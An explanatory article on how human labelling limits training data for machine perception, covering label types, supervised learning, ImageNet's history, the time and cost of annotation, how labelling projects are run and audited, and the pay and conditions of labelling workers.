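# Human labelling as a limit on training data for machine perception

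## What is a label, and why does a perception system need one?

A perception system is software that turns the signals from a camera, a radar or a lidar (a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses) into a description of what is present and where. Driverless taxis, warehouse robots and programs that read medical scans all have one. Nobody has written rules that distinguish a pedestrian from a lamp post in every light and from every angle, so engineers have mostly let the software learn from examples. Each example pairs a recording with the right answer, which has usually come from a person.

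That answer is the label, or annotation, which may be a class name, a box or an outline. Recordings without labels are raw data. A camera on a car produces raw data for as long as the car drives, but labelling takes up people's working hours. Much of the argument about who leads in machine perception, and about whether a carmaker with millions of cameras on the road has an advantage, therefore depends on whether the supply of recordings or of labels limits the training set.

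### One photograph, step by step

Suppose a model is being trained on a photograph of a street with a bus in it, labelled "bus". The computer stores the photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, which give the amounts of red, green and blue. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. It takes in the photograph and returns a probability for each class on its list. Partway through training, it might return 0.5 for "van", 0.4 for "bus" and 0.1 for "lorry".

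The prediction is then compared with the label. The usual measure of error, or loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled class. Here the model gave "bus" a probability of 0.4, so the loss is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. A probability of 1 would give a loss of zero, and a probability of 0.01 would give 4.6. *Introduction to Learning*, a chapter of an online MIT textbook on computer vision, does the same calculation for a photograph of a guitarfish, where the model also gave the true class a probability of about 40 percent.

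The loss then determines how the parameters change. Just before the model computes its probabilities it has a raw score for each class, and calculus gives a simple rule for those scores: the correction is the probability minus the label, where the label counts as 1 for the right class and 0 for every other. For "bus" that makes 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, for "van" +0.5 and for "lorry" +0.1. Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its correction, so "bus" goes up and the other two go down. A procedure called backpropagation works out, layer by layer from the output back to the input, how each parameter contributed to the error. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* stresses how small each adjustment is: accuracy comes from repeating the process over thousands or millions of examples. Over the whole training set, the aim is to find the parameters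 with the lowest average loss:

(1/N) × Σ loss(model's prediction for example i, label of example i)

This is supervised learning, training a model to reproduce the labels attached to its examples. Without the label the procedure stops halfway. The model still returns 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, but there is nothing to subtract from them, hence no loss and no direction in which to move the parameters. A thousand hours of unlabelled street video would leave the model exactly as it was. (Other kinds of training take their targets from the recording itself and need no human labels.)

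### What people mark, from a word to a track

A single word, such as "bus", is about the simplest label a person can give a picture. It records that a class is present, and a model can learn from it which appearances go with the name. It doesn't record where the object is, so a model that had learned to recognise bus shelters instead would still do well on many bus photographs. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, added a task with object locations partly to check that models learned the object and not its surroundings. Bearman, Russakovsky and colleagues (2015), in *What's the Point*, found a related problem when they trained models to mark out whole objects from class names alone. A model could satisfy the loss with a high score at just one pixel, so it could mark only a small part of the object or label nearly everything as background.

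A point label is a single click on the bus, which links the name to a location in the image. It doesn't show where the bus ends and the road begins. Bearman and colleagues addressed this by adding a separate estimate of how likely each pixel was to belong to any object. Using the clicks and the estimate together raised the overlap between predicted and true regions by 12.9 percentage points over training on class names.

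A bounding box is a rectangle around one object. Russakovsky and colleagues followed the rule that it should be as small as possible while containing every visible part of the object. If a parked car hides a pedestrian's legs, the box stops where the legs disappear, because labellers would disagree about the hidden part. A model can learn the position, size and number of objects from boxes. When every bus has a box, the model can also learn from the rest of the picture, which certainly contains no buses. But a forgotten box trains the model to treat a real bus as background.

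A box around a cyclist also contains a good deal of road, whereas a segmentation mask marks exactly which pixels belong to the object or class. *From colouring-in to pointillism* (Benenson and Ferrari, 2022) compares making one to filling in a colouring book. Giving every pixel a class means labelling almost 2.5 million pixels in a 1920 by 1280 image, the size of the front-camera images in one Waymo dataset. A mask is the natural label for road, sky and grass, which do not come in countable pieces. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes two kinds of mask. One only gives each pixel a class, so two overlapping pedestrians merge into one patch. The other outlines each object separately, and the COCO dataset has 2.5 million objects outlined this way.

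None of these flat labels gives the distance to an object, which a driverless car needs. In a lidar scan, labellers can draw a three-dimensional box, called a cuboid, around each object. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) describes the version used at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. Each cuboid is defined by seven numbers: three for the position of its centre, three for its length, width and height, and one for its heading, the direction the object faces. The heading matters because a car's likely next move depends on it.

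In video, labels can also link an object across frames. If a labeller gives a cyclist the same identifier in every frame, the separate cuboids form a track. A model can learn from the track how cyclists move, and that the cyclist who comes out from behind a van is the one who went behind it. The Waymo set has about 12 million cuboids on about 113,000 tracks, an average of roughly 106 cuboids per object, or between ten and eleven seconds at ten labelled scans a second.

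### Ground truth, for training and for testing

Researchers call the labels they treat as correct the ground truth. The term somewhat overstates how certain those labels are. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) shows six people disagreeing about whether certain photographs contained a Burmese cat. For hard classes, the ground truth is the answer that enough labellers agreed on.

Developers also need labels to test a model. A model with millions of parameters can come close to memorising its training examples, so a good score on them is weak evidence that it will do well on new ones. Developers therefore keep a test set out of training and count the model's errors on it. In the 2012 edition of the contest that Russakovsky and colleagues describe, entrants received 1,281,167 labelled training images and 50,000 labelled validation images, which developers use to compare versions of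 a model while they work on it. The organisers kept the labels for another 100,000 test images secret and scored the predictions that entrants sent in. One awkward result, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), is that most researchers now evaluate on the validation images, because those labels are public.

What a test score measures depends on how the test set differs from the training set. Sun and colleagues took their 150 test scenes from a separate geographical area so that the score would measure how well a model performs on streets outside its training data.

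Labelling a test set costs less than labelling a training set, but test labels are harder to do without. A team that could train a system without human labels would still want trustworthy ones to check whether it worked. A wrong training label is one bad example among many, whereas a wrong test label makes a correct answer count as an error. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of their test images by hand and found five wrong labels.

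### How ImageNet made hand labelling the usual route

Until 2009, labelled image sets were small. Caltech 101 had about 9,000 pictures, PASCAL VOC 30,000 and LabelMe 37,000. According to Understanding AI, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had checked the Caltech pictures herself over a few months. In 2007, when she had just arrived at Princeton, she set out to build a collection that would cover nearly every kind of object people encounter. A mentor told her she had taken the idea too far, and many colleagues doubted that existing algorithms could use so much data.

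Photographs for ImageNet were plentiful. Deng and colleagues put the number on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, at more than 3 billion. But only about one image-search result in ten showed what the searcher had asked for, so people had to check every candidate. Li and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, later described the task as 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidate images each, and three people to check each image. At their figure of two images a second, one person working without a break would need 600 million seconds, or 19 years. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, made the project feasible. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part between 2007 and 2010. The first release, in 2009, had 3.2 million labelled images in 5,247 categories, and by 2014 ImageNet had grown to 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories.

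It had little effect at first. In 2010 Li's group started a yearly contest on a subset of 1,000 categories, scored by top-5 error, the share of images whose true class was not among the model's five best guesses. The winner that year had an error of 28.2 percent. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a large neural network, now usually called AlexNet, and got 16.4 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the best rival team. A year later the great majority of entrants used the same type of network. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning error fell to 2.25 percent in 2017, compared with about 5 percent for a trained person, after which the organisers retired the classification contest.

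AlexNet's success depended on computing power as well as labels. The designs behind it were decades old, but graphics processors had only recently become fast enough to train a network of that size. In a preface to a later reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the Toronto team wrote that such networks had "needed far more labeled data and hugely more computation". Picking one class out of 1,000 supplies about 10 bits of information, so the 1.2 million ImageNet labels supplied about 12 million bits to set the network's 60 million parameters. The team judged this too little to prevent memorising, so they enlarged the training set with shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs, for which the original labels still held.

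The lasting lesson was that more labelled images meant better vision. ImageNet itself remained useful for what *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls pre-training, in which developers train a model on ImageNet's labels before training it further on their own task.

### Why software cannot simply do the labelling

Having a program write the labels would save all this work, but the program would already need the ability that the labels are meant to teach. Full Stack Economics' *Tesla is finally getting serious about self-driving* points out that a program able to label street images accurately could go straight into the car as its perception system.

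Suppose we use the model's own output for the bus photograph, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, as the label. Prediction minus label is then zero for every class, so the parameters don't change. If we instead use the model's top guess, "van", as the label, the parameters change to make "van" more likely, and the model becomes surer of its mistake.

A better program could supply the labels, and the new model can then learn what that program gets right, along with its systematic errors. Li and Deng considered partly automatic labelling for ImageNet and named this as the drawback: "Machine-generated datasets can only match the best algorithms of the time." The warning holds for the simple version of the idea but is too strong as a general law. Random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, and the limit is strict only when the labelling program works from the same signals, and under the same time pressure,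 as the system it is meant to train.

*Scalable Scene Flow from Point Clouds in the Real World* (2021) mentions a public dataset of more than 1,000 hours of driving in which the recording car's own perception system, not people, labelled the objects. The hand-labelled Waymo set covers 6.4 hours. A detector trained on the larger set would learn to imitate the system that labelled it, including any tendency to miss, say, cyclists at dusk.

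Even a hand-labelled dataset may leave most of its recordings unlabelled. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) contains 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each. *OmniScene* (2025), which still uses the dataset as a standard test, reports that these scenes hold over 390,000 lidar scans, with labels at two moments in each second. Sun and colleagues put the number of labelled scans at 40,000, so about nine in ten have no labels. Part of the reason is that scans a twentieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so labelling all of them would add little. The gap alone therefore does not prove that the developers were short of labels.

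If labels are the limit, a company that doubles its recordings but keeps the same labelling budget (the money or worker hours for making and checking labels) will not get a larger training set, though it may get a better chosen one. If recordings are the limit, because the situations that matter rarely happen in front of a camera, additional labellers would have nothing new to label.

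## How long does it take a person to label an image or a video?

Labelling can take seconds or hours. In *Looks Can be Deceiving* (2026), 187 people chose a damage class for buildings already outlined in aerial photographs, and the median time per outline was between 1.3 and 2 seconds. The hardest street scenes in a dataset of bad-weather driving, described below, took 8 hours and 40 minutes each.

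Before anything is drawn, somebody has to find the objects and decide what they are, and somebody usually checks the result afterwards. Published times are hard to compare because some cover all of these steps and others cover only the drawing.

### Finding, naming and drawing

Lin and colleagues split the labelling of the COCO dataset into three stages and reported the hours for each. In the first stage, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk noted which of 91 kinds of object appeared in each of 328,000 photographs. Asking 91 yes-or-no questions about every photograph would have cost too much, so the workers went through 11 broad groups, such as animals, and looked for dogs and cats only if they saw an animal. This still took about 20,000 worker hours, partly because eight people went over each image to catch what the others had missed.

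In the second stage, workers marked every object of the classes found with a cross, again with eight people per image, which took about 10,000 hours. In the third, a single worker outlined each object, which took over 22 hours per 1,000 outlines, or 79 seconds each. At that rate, the 2.5 million outlines would take 55,000 hours and all three stages 85,000, though Lin and colleagues give the total only as "over 70,000".

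Cheng, Parkhi and Kirillov (2021), in *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation*, worked out what this means for one object. Naming comes to 28.8 seconds and spotting to 14.4, counting the time of all eight workers. COCO's workers drew outlines and not boxes, so for boxes Cheng and colleagues borrowed a figure of 7 seconds from an earlier experiment, in which people clicked on an object's outermost points. The sums are:

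28.8 + 14.4 + 7.0 = 50.2 seconds for a box

28.8 + 14.4 + 79.2 = 122.4 seconds for a mask

Drawing a mask therefore takes 11 times as long as drawing a box, but only 2.4 times as long if the time spent finding and naming the object is included. People tend to quote the larger ratio, which overstates the time boxes save unless the objects have already been found. About 86 percent of the time spent on a box goes on finding and naming the object, so a faster drawing tool would save little time.

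Drawing speeds measured in 2026 are close to the old ones. *Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average of four seconds per box, plus one second to move to the next image. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues had crowd workers relabel four well-known datasets for *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), and the average time to draw or check a box ranged from 6.3 to 11.6 seconds. Researchers still plan with the older numbers. *Latent Commonality Expectation-Maximisation for Box-supervised Tree Crown Instance Segmentation* (2026) uses an earlier user study to assume 7 seconds for a box around a treetop and 54 seconds for an outline.

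*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) reports 44 seconds for each box around a pedestrian in KITTI, a set of street scenes. That looks high next to the 7.3 seconds per box that the 2026 project got on KITTI images. Search time probably explains most of the gap. In the earlier project, three people looked through each image for pedestrians who had no box yet, and the 44 seconds include that search, whereas the worker in the 2026 project started from a point that somebody else had placed on the object.

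### Why some pictures take hours

The simplest reason some images take longer to label is that they contain more objects. For *Weakly Supervised Virus Capsid Detection with Image-Level Annotations in Electron Microscopy Images* (2025), six experts labelled 85 pieces of microscope images in three ways: drawing boxes around viruses, marking their centres, and saying whether any virus was present. Boxes and centre points took longer when more viruses were visible, since each virus needed its own mark. The time needed to say whether any virus was present did not rise in the same way. To limit the work in crowded images, COCO's organisers had workers label 10 to 15 objects of one class, then paint over the rest as a single "crowd" region.

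Labelling takes longer when there are more classes because people have to check each image even for classes that aren't in it. In their 2026 project, Penquitt and colleagues had three people search each image separately for every class. Each search took 2.5 seconds on average on COCO images, so with 80 classes and three people, searching took ten minutes per image before anyone drew a box. Drawing and checking the boxes then took under two and a half minutes per image, with about ten objects per image and two people per box. For KITTI, which has only seven classes in that project, the searches took a little over a minute per image.

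Rare objects lengthen the search because most of the images contain nothing to mark. For *SearchAD* (2026), a set of driving images for testing how well software finds rare objects, labellers had to inspect every image, including those that looked irrelevant. They spent more than a minute on each image, which then went through at least two reviews. The project took eight months.

Labelling time also depends on the detail required. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) describes street scenes from 50 cities, most of them German, labelled at two levels of detail. For the fine version, labellers gave every pixel one of 30 classes and outlined each person and vehicle separately. An average image contained about 7 people and 12 vehicles, and took more than an hour and a half to label and check. For the coarse version, labellers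 had less than seven minutes per image to draw rough shapes, with the one rule that a shape must not spill over into another class.

The coarse labels are better than the difference in time would suggest. They cover about 68 percent of the pixels, compared with 97 percent for the fine ones, and the two agree on 97 percent of the pixels they both cover. Annotators therefore spend the extra 80 minutes or more mostly on the edges of objects and on the small or awkward regions that a rough shape leaves out. Whether this detail is worth the extra time depends on the task, and it matters for tasks such as steering a car closely past a cyclist, which requires locating the ends of the handlebars.

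Fine detail can take this long to label even with few classes. The 11 volunteers who labelled photographs of rice fields for *Global Rice Multi-Class Segmentation Dataset (RiceSEG)* (2025) used only six classes and needed 30 to 90 minutes per image. They spent 2,440 hours on labelling and another 800 on verification and corrections.

Poor visibility adds to the labelling time. For *MUSES* (Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues, 2024), people labelled 2,500 street images from Switzerland, 2,000 of which showed night, fog, rain or snow. The work took 11,827 hours, or about 4.7 hours per image. Labellers had to decide whether a dark smear was a car, several cars or something nobody could identify, and the rules had a separate label for each kind of doubt. They first worked from the photograph alone, then revised their labels using lidar scans, neighbouring video frames and a recording of the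 same place in good weather. After each stage, a different person looked for mistakes and corrected them.

Brödermann and colleagues also sorted the images by difficulty. An easy image took 3 hours in total, a medium one 5 hours and 40 minutes, a hard one 7 hours and 20 minutes, and the nine hardest 8 hours and 40 minutes each. Multiplying these times by the number of images in each group gives about 6,230 hours of drawing and 5,600 of checking, so checking took nearly half the total time.

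Weather explains only part of the gap in labelling time between Cityscapes and MUSES. In the first stage, an easy MUSES image took 75 minutes with checking, slightly less than the Cityscapes average, and the hardest took 4 hours and 40 minutes, nearly four times as long as an easy one. Difficulty therefore matters a great deal, but the second stage, which was a choice about quality, roughly doubled the time for every group.

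Objects that blend into their background perhaps take the longest to label. *Let Human Sketches Help* (2025) gives a time of about 60 minutes for the mask of a camouflaged object, compared with 3 seconds for a box and 2 for a point. These are round figures, and the 3 seconds can hardly include finding the object.

### Video

Marking when something happens in a video is slow even if nobody draws anything. For *RoboGaze* (2026), seven people with training in robotics or related fields watched 914 computer-generated clips of robots and marked each moment where something went wrong, such as a gripper passing through a glass. They watched each clip once, watched it again to find possible faults, then moved back and forth through each fault at reduced speed to mark its start and end to a tenth of a second. Labelling a clip once took about 24 times its length. Labelling all the clips twice, independently,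 took 245 hours, and training, settling disagreements and further checks brought the total to 456 hours.

Labelling time depended far more on the length of the clips than on their number. The 14 percent of clips longer than 40 seconds took nearly half of the total time.

Outlining objects in video takes even longer. *SPOC* (2025) needed masks of the parts of an object that had already changed, such as the chopped part of a vegetable. Seven professional labellers spent 350 hours on about 1,160 short clips, or about 18 minutes per clip.

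Labelling every frame of ordinary driving video with Cityscapes masks would be impractical. The Cityscapes camera recorded 17 frames a second, so one second of its video would take more than 25 hours to label, about 92,000 times real time. Cordts and colleagues instead finely labelled 5,000 of the several hundred thousand frames they recorded, each taken from a 30-frame snippet. Another option is to label a few frames by hand and have software fill in the labels for the frames between them. Most labels in the Caltech pedestrian dataset were made this way, and Cordts and colleagues judged their quality to be significantly worse.

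### What an hour of labelling costs

*Neglected Free Lunch* (Han, Choe and colleagues, 2023) gives an unusually complete account of labelling costs. In January 2022, Han, Choe and colleagues repeated the first stage of COCO, in which workers name the classes in an image, on 82,783 images. Workers in the United States received $2 for a batch of 20 images. The median batch took 12.1 minutes, or 36 seconds per image, which works out to $9.92 an hour. Including Amazon's 20 percent fee, each image cost 12 cents and the whole set just under $10,000.

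That price covered one worker per image, and on average one worker found only 62 percent of the classes present. Ten workers per image would have cost about $100,000, more than the team could afford. Sorting candidate pictures for ImageNet was far cheaper, at $1.50 for 480. The worker only had to click on the pictures that showed one named class, and the median time was just over a second per picture.

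Wages vary by country. For their 2026 project, Penquitt and colleagues paid labellers in India €4.50 an hour for 5,000 hours of work, or €22,500 in total. With this budget they could relabel COCO's 5,000 validation images, but could not afford to relabel its roughly 118,000 training images.

At these two rates, a labeller would earn about 34 US cents or 15 euro cents for a COCO mask, including the search, about $15 or €7 for a fine Cityscapes image, and about $47 or €21 for an average MUSES image. The true costs were probably higher, because wages don't include management, software or the labelling company's margin, and because Cordts and colleagues had the fine Cityscapes labels done in-house.

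Some images need an expert labeller. A crowd worker can recognise a bus, but outlining a tumour in a scan may require a radiologist. At an illustrative wage of $200 an hour, a ten-minute outline would cost $33, compared with $1.65 at the crowdsourcing rate. Experts can also need training. The seven labellers of *RoboGaze* spent 49 of the project's 456 hours on training and practice.

### An hour of driving with eight cameras

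A car with eight cameras that each record 10 images a second collects 8 × 10 × 3,600 = 288,000 images in an hour of driving. At the Cityscapes rate of 1.5 hours per image, labelling them all would take 432,000 worker hours, or a year's work for 216 people at 2,000 hours each.

No sensible company would label every frame, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Suppose it labels one image in 200, which is one every 20 seconds from each camera. Cordts and colleagues picked their coarse images in a similar way, one every 20 seconds or 20 metres. That leaves 1,440 images to label. The table uses the crowdsourcing wage of $9.92 an hour.

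| What people label | Images | Worker hours | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image, fine masks | 288,000 | 432,000 | $4.3 million |
| Every image, coarse masks | 288,000 | 33,600 | $333,000 |
| One image in 200, fine masks | 1,440 | 2,160 | $21,400 |
| One image in 200, coarse masks | 1,440 | 168 | $1,700 |

Even with one image in 200, fine masks would take one person more than a year. If the car recorded for eight hours a day, each day would add over eight years of work for one person. These times are for drawing by hand, and a model that proposes outlines for people to correct can shorten them. But a driverless car may also need other labels, such as the labelled road maps in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which took about 160 hours per square kilometre.

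Recording is cheap by comparison, though the prices here are assumptions. A colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels, the size from the MUSES camera, takes up 6.2 megabytes uncompressed, so the hour fills about 1.8 terabytes. At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing it would cost $36 a month, and much less with compression. If the car and a paid driver cost $100 for the hour, recording the hour and storing it for a month would cost $136. Fine masks for one image in 200 would cost about 160 times as much. Even if recording and storage cost ten times what is assumed here, the masks would still cost about 16 times as much. When customers drive, as with cars already sold to the public, the company doesn't pay a driver.

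The gap is much smaller with coarse masks. Labelling them costs $1,700, about 12 times the assumed cost of recording, and at the Indian wage the labellers' pay would be only about €760. For a company that needs only rough labels on a small sample of its video, cars and drivers could cost nearly as much as labellers.

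## How is labelling organised, and how are mistakes caught?

Drawing and checking labels take up most of the hours in a labelling project, but much of the labels' value depends on earlier choices, such as which recordings to label and how to treat a cyclist who has just got off the bicycle. Published accounts often leave these choices out. The nuScenes team documented many of theirs years after creating the dataset, which contains 1,000 driving scenes.

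### From recording to release

Labelling starts with choosing which moments to label. According to *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025), the nuScenes cameras took 12 pictures a second and the lidar made 20 scans. The team labelled two moments in each second, picking ones when the scan and the pictures lined up in time. If it found no acceptable match, it threw out the whole scene. This strictness makes sense because software transfers the boxes from the scan to the photographs, and poor alignment would put a correct box in the wrong place.

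The team later wanted flat images with boxes and masks. It chose 93,000 images from almost 500 recording sessions rather than label the 1.4 million nuScenes photographs it already had, because those came from only 83 sessions and many were nearly the same. The team used software to pick about three quarters of the new set for images that looked difficult, and drew the rest at random so that ordinary driving would still be represented.

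The next step is to set the classes and the instructions. Scale AI labelled nuScenes, and its *Private Docs Introduction* lists the classes it offered customers in 2021. Customers could ask for at most six types of label in a single image task. They also had to state the smallest object to label, in pixels, and how much of an object could be hidden before the labeller should skip it. Other rules cover unusual cases, such as including an open door in a car's box and drawing no box around a pedestrian's reflection in a shop window.

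Two careful teams can write opposite rules for labelling partly hidden objects. ImageNet's boxes cover only the visible part of an object, whereas Scale AI's labellers estimated the hidden part of a pedestrian in a photograph. Either rule works, but a model trained on a mixture of the two would get contradictory labels for the same kind of picture. It therefore helps when developers publish their instructions. *Mixed Signals* (2025), which presents a set of lidar scans from several vehicles, includes its labelling instructions in an appendix.

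New labellers then practise. Managers often give them examples with settled answers, and mix more of these into later work to see whose accuracy is dropping. Software usually does some of the drawing during labelling. For nuScenes, labellers placed boxes at some moments and a program filled in the positions between them. The team also deleted every box that contained no lidar or radar points. Fong and colleagues admit that this favours some systems over others. A pedestrian detected by the lidar but not visible to the cameras still has a box, so a camera-only system loses marks for missing someone it could not have seen.

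*MESSI* (Pinkovich, Matalon and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement for drawing and then reviewing labels, used on 2,525 drone photographs of Israeli cities. A contractor's annotators drew the masks, and other annotators checked a fixed share of them. The researchers were supposed to check only a share of the masks that came through, but they checked nearly all of them. Anyone who found a mistake wrote a note on the image and sent it back to the first stage.

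The nuScenes team also checked its contractor's labels itself. The contractor, Scale AI, had run several rounds of checks but never documented them, which Fong and colleagues call typical of outside suppliers. The team opened every track in a 3D viewer and checked the object's class and size once, and its position and direction in every labelled frame. Since it is easy to lose the overview in such a viewer, the team also made a video of each scene with the boxes drawn in, and found several unlabelled objects. Finally, software listed suspicious cases for people to correct, such as vehicles of unusual size and cars whose front was marked on one of the long sides.

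Unlike a review, an audit is meant to estimate how many mistakes are left. *CROWD* (2026), a collection of dashcam video with boxes drawn by software, describes a clear procedure. A reviewer marks every box in a sample of frames as correct, as having no object in it, or as having the wrong class, and then draws a box around every object that has none. The results give precision, the share of boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects that have a correct box. An auditor who checked only existing boxes could measure precision but would not find objects without boxes. To check a track, the reviewer watches a short video zoomed in on one box and records whether it stays on the same object throughout.

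The last step is to release a numbered version. For a public dataset, this includes hiding people's identities. The nuScenes team used software to blur faces and number plates, then looked through the 1,000 2D images with the largest pedestrians and removed about 50. Later corrections need a new version number because scores on the old and new labels aren't comparable.

### Is a cyclist pushing a bicycle a pedestrian?

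In Scale AI's list of labels, a person riding a bicycle was a "cyclist", and one cuboid covered both the rider and the bicycle. A person pushing a bicycle was a "pedestrian with object", also in one cuboid. When a cyclist got off, the labeller ended the first track and began another in the next frame. Kitware's *MEVA Annotation Definitions*, a set of rules for labelling activities in video, instead gives the bicycle and the person separate tracks at all times, even during the ride, although a motorcycle and its rider share a box.

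The distinction matters because a car has to predict where people will go. Caesar and colleagues report that in nuScenes, moving pedestrians average 1.3 metres a second and moving bicycles average 4. Somebody pushing a bicycle moves at walking speed but can be riding a moment later.

Suppose a company has labelled a million people as either "pedestrian" or "cyclist". It instructed labellers to treat anyone pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian and to leave the bicycle out of the box. The engineers now want a separate class for people pushing bicycles, but the old labels don't distinguish them from other pedestrians. If 900,000 of the million are pedestrians and checking each one takes three seconds, checking them all would take 750 hours. If one in a hundred has a bicycle, redrawing those 9,000 boxes at seven seconds each would add less than 18 hours. Finding these people would take nearly all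 the time, though software that picks out pedestrians close to a bicycle could shorten the search. Until the work is done, the same sight will be labelled one way in the old examples and another way in the new ones.

Reducing the number of classes after labelling takes almost no work. Caesar and colleagues had 23 classes and wanted fewer for their detection contest, so they merged similar ones and dropped those with under 10,000 labels, which left ten. Nobody had to look at the recordings again. This is a good reason to label in finer classes than the current model needs, as long as labellers can tell them apart.

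In a paper on labelling, ASAM, a standards organisation for the car industry, lists another option, which is to have people label the relation between two objects, such as a pedestrian and a bicycle. If the data contain a box for the person, a box for the bicycle, and a note of whether the person is riding or pushing it, a program can produce either of the definitions above. The company pays for an extra box and a note each time so that it can change its definition later without relabelling the data.

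### Crowds, contractors and employees

Crowdsourcing is the cheapest way to buy many simple labels, and it is fast because thousands of people work at once. But a worker who stays for ten minutes will not study a forty-page manual, so the organiser has to split the job into questions that need almost no training, and ask several people each question to get reliable labels. Strangers also see the recordings, which rules out crowdsourcing for a secret prototype or a hospital's scans.

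A labelling firm trains its workers, supplies the drawing software and signs a confidentiality agreement. The customer pays the firm's margin and cannot see how the work is done. Misunderstandings are slow to fix. An engineer who notices that labellers are drawing boxes around the shadows of lorries has to change the instructions, send them to the firm, wait for the next batch and check it.

At Tesla's AI Day in 2021, Andrej Karpathy, then head of the company's vision team, said that Tesla was working with an outside labelling firm when he arrived about four years earlier. He said the delays were extremely long and the quality was poor, so Tesla took all its labelling in-house. By 2021 Tesla had more than 1,000 professional labellers, who worked in the United States alongside the engineers. It also wrote its own labelling software, which tracked the speed and quality of each person's work.

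Tesla gave no error rates for the supplier or for itself, and the event was partly meant to attract recruits, so this is one customer's judgement, not a measured comparison. Still, the reasons are plausible for a company that changes its definitions often, because an engineer who can walk over to the labellers can settle the question of the lorry shadows the same morning.

Wages are a large fixed cost. A thousand people working 2,000 hours a year supply two million hours, which would cost $40 million at an assumed $20 an hour. That would pay for careful masks on about 1.3 million selected images, or on every frame from less than five hours of driving with eight cameras each recording ten images a second. Tesla found this too slow as well. It switched from outlining objects in single images to labelling them once in a 3D reconstruction, from which software projected the labels into all the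 camera views. It then moved to a largely automatic pipeline.

Tesla was still recruiting full-time labellers after the automation, between July and September 2025. The jobs were on site in Draper, Utah, and involved labelling images and video from its cars and for its humanoid robot, Optimus. Applicants needed no experience.

### Scale AI after the Meta deal

Scale AI grew with the driverless-car industry, then moved into chatbots as spending shifted there. By 2025 its clients included OpenAI, Microsoft and the US Defense Department, according to *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP article published in Dawn. That year Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, whose co-founder Alexandr Wang left to run Meta's AI work.

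The deal was awkward for several of Scale's customers because a competitor now owned a large part of the firm. A labelling firm sees samples of its customers' data and, in their instructions, a fairly exact description of what they want their next model to do. OpenAI said soon afterwards that it was phasing out its work with Scale, and Google reportedly planned to leave too. The break may not have been complete or permanent, since *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) lists both among the laboratories that Scale's "frontier data" team helps. Scale confirmed in December 2026 that it was cutting jobs in that team, and said it was still investing in the business.

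The company is meanwhile moving away from labelling. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, reported in July that its business in AI applications for companies was on course to overtake its data business within 18 months. Much of the recent demand for labelling has been for specialists who judge a chatbot's answers in chemistry or law, so Scale's shift is weak evidence that fewer people are labelling images. The one market estimate in Dawn, by the consultancy Grand View Research, covers all kinds of labelling. It values the market at $3.8 billion in 2024 and forecasts more than $17 billion within five years.

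### Who does the work, and on what terms

The sociologist Antonio Casilli interviewed labelling workers from 30 countries. Dawn reports that most were between 18 and 30, lived in low-wage countries and earned little for their level of education. One worker in the article, a Venezuelan living in Colombia, works for five labelling platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents per task.

The harshest complaints come from Kenya. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of an association of 800 labellers in Nairobi, described spending days outlining wounds in photographs of corpses without any psychological support. The article also says that Remotasks, which Scale owns, pays around one cent for tasks that can take hours. Workers have sued Scale in the United States over unpaid wages, their status as contractors and exposure to disturbing material.

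Scale would not comment on the lawsuits. It told AFP that it pays at least the local minimum wage per hour, warns people before sensitive tasks, lets them stop at any time and offers a support hotline. The claim about pay is hard to reconcile with one cent for hours of work. Part of the difference may be that each side counts different hours, because a platform can pay a decent rate for time on a task and nothing for the wait before it.

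Unpaid waiting cuts data workers' earnings in the United States. The Communications Workers of America surveyed 160 of these workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. They reported a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $435 a week. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, a quarter spent more than eight, and only 30 percent were paid for that time. Counting three unpaid hours lowers the average to $13.59 an hour, and counting eight lowers it to $11.76. A union ran the survey and the respondents did all kinds of data work, so the figures are only a rough guide to labelling for machine perception.

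Of the workers surveyed, 87 percent said they regularly got tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. More than half of those with a target time for each task thought it was often too short to do the work accurately. Labellers who hurry are more likely to miss a distant pedestrian than a bus.

### What audits of well-known datasets found

Missing objects are the most common labelling error. In the 2026 relabelling by Penquitt and colleagues, the number of labelled objects rose by 5 percent in Cityscapes, 9 percent in Pascal VOC, 40 percent in COCO and 60 percent in KITTI. Wrong class names were rare.

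The largest of these increases need careful interpretation because Penquitt and colleagues labelled objects in regions that the original datasets had treated differently. KITTI's makers had marked parts of their images as "don't care" regions, where nobody was meant to label anything, and COCO's labellers had covered dense groups with a single "crowd" region. Penquitt and colleagues also counted errors a second time, leaving out objects less than 40 pixels tall and those on which fewer than 80 percent of annotators agreed. The table gives both counts as percentages of the original labels.

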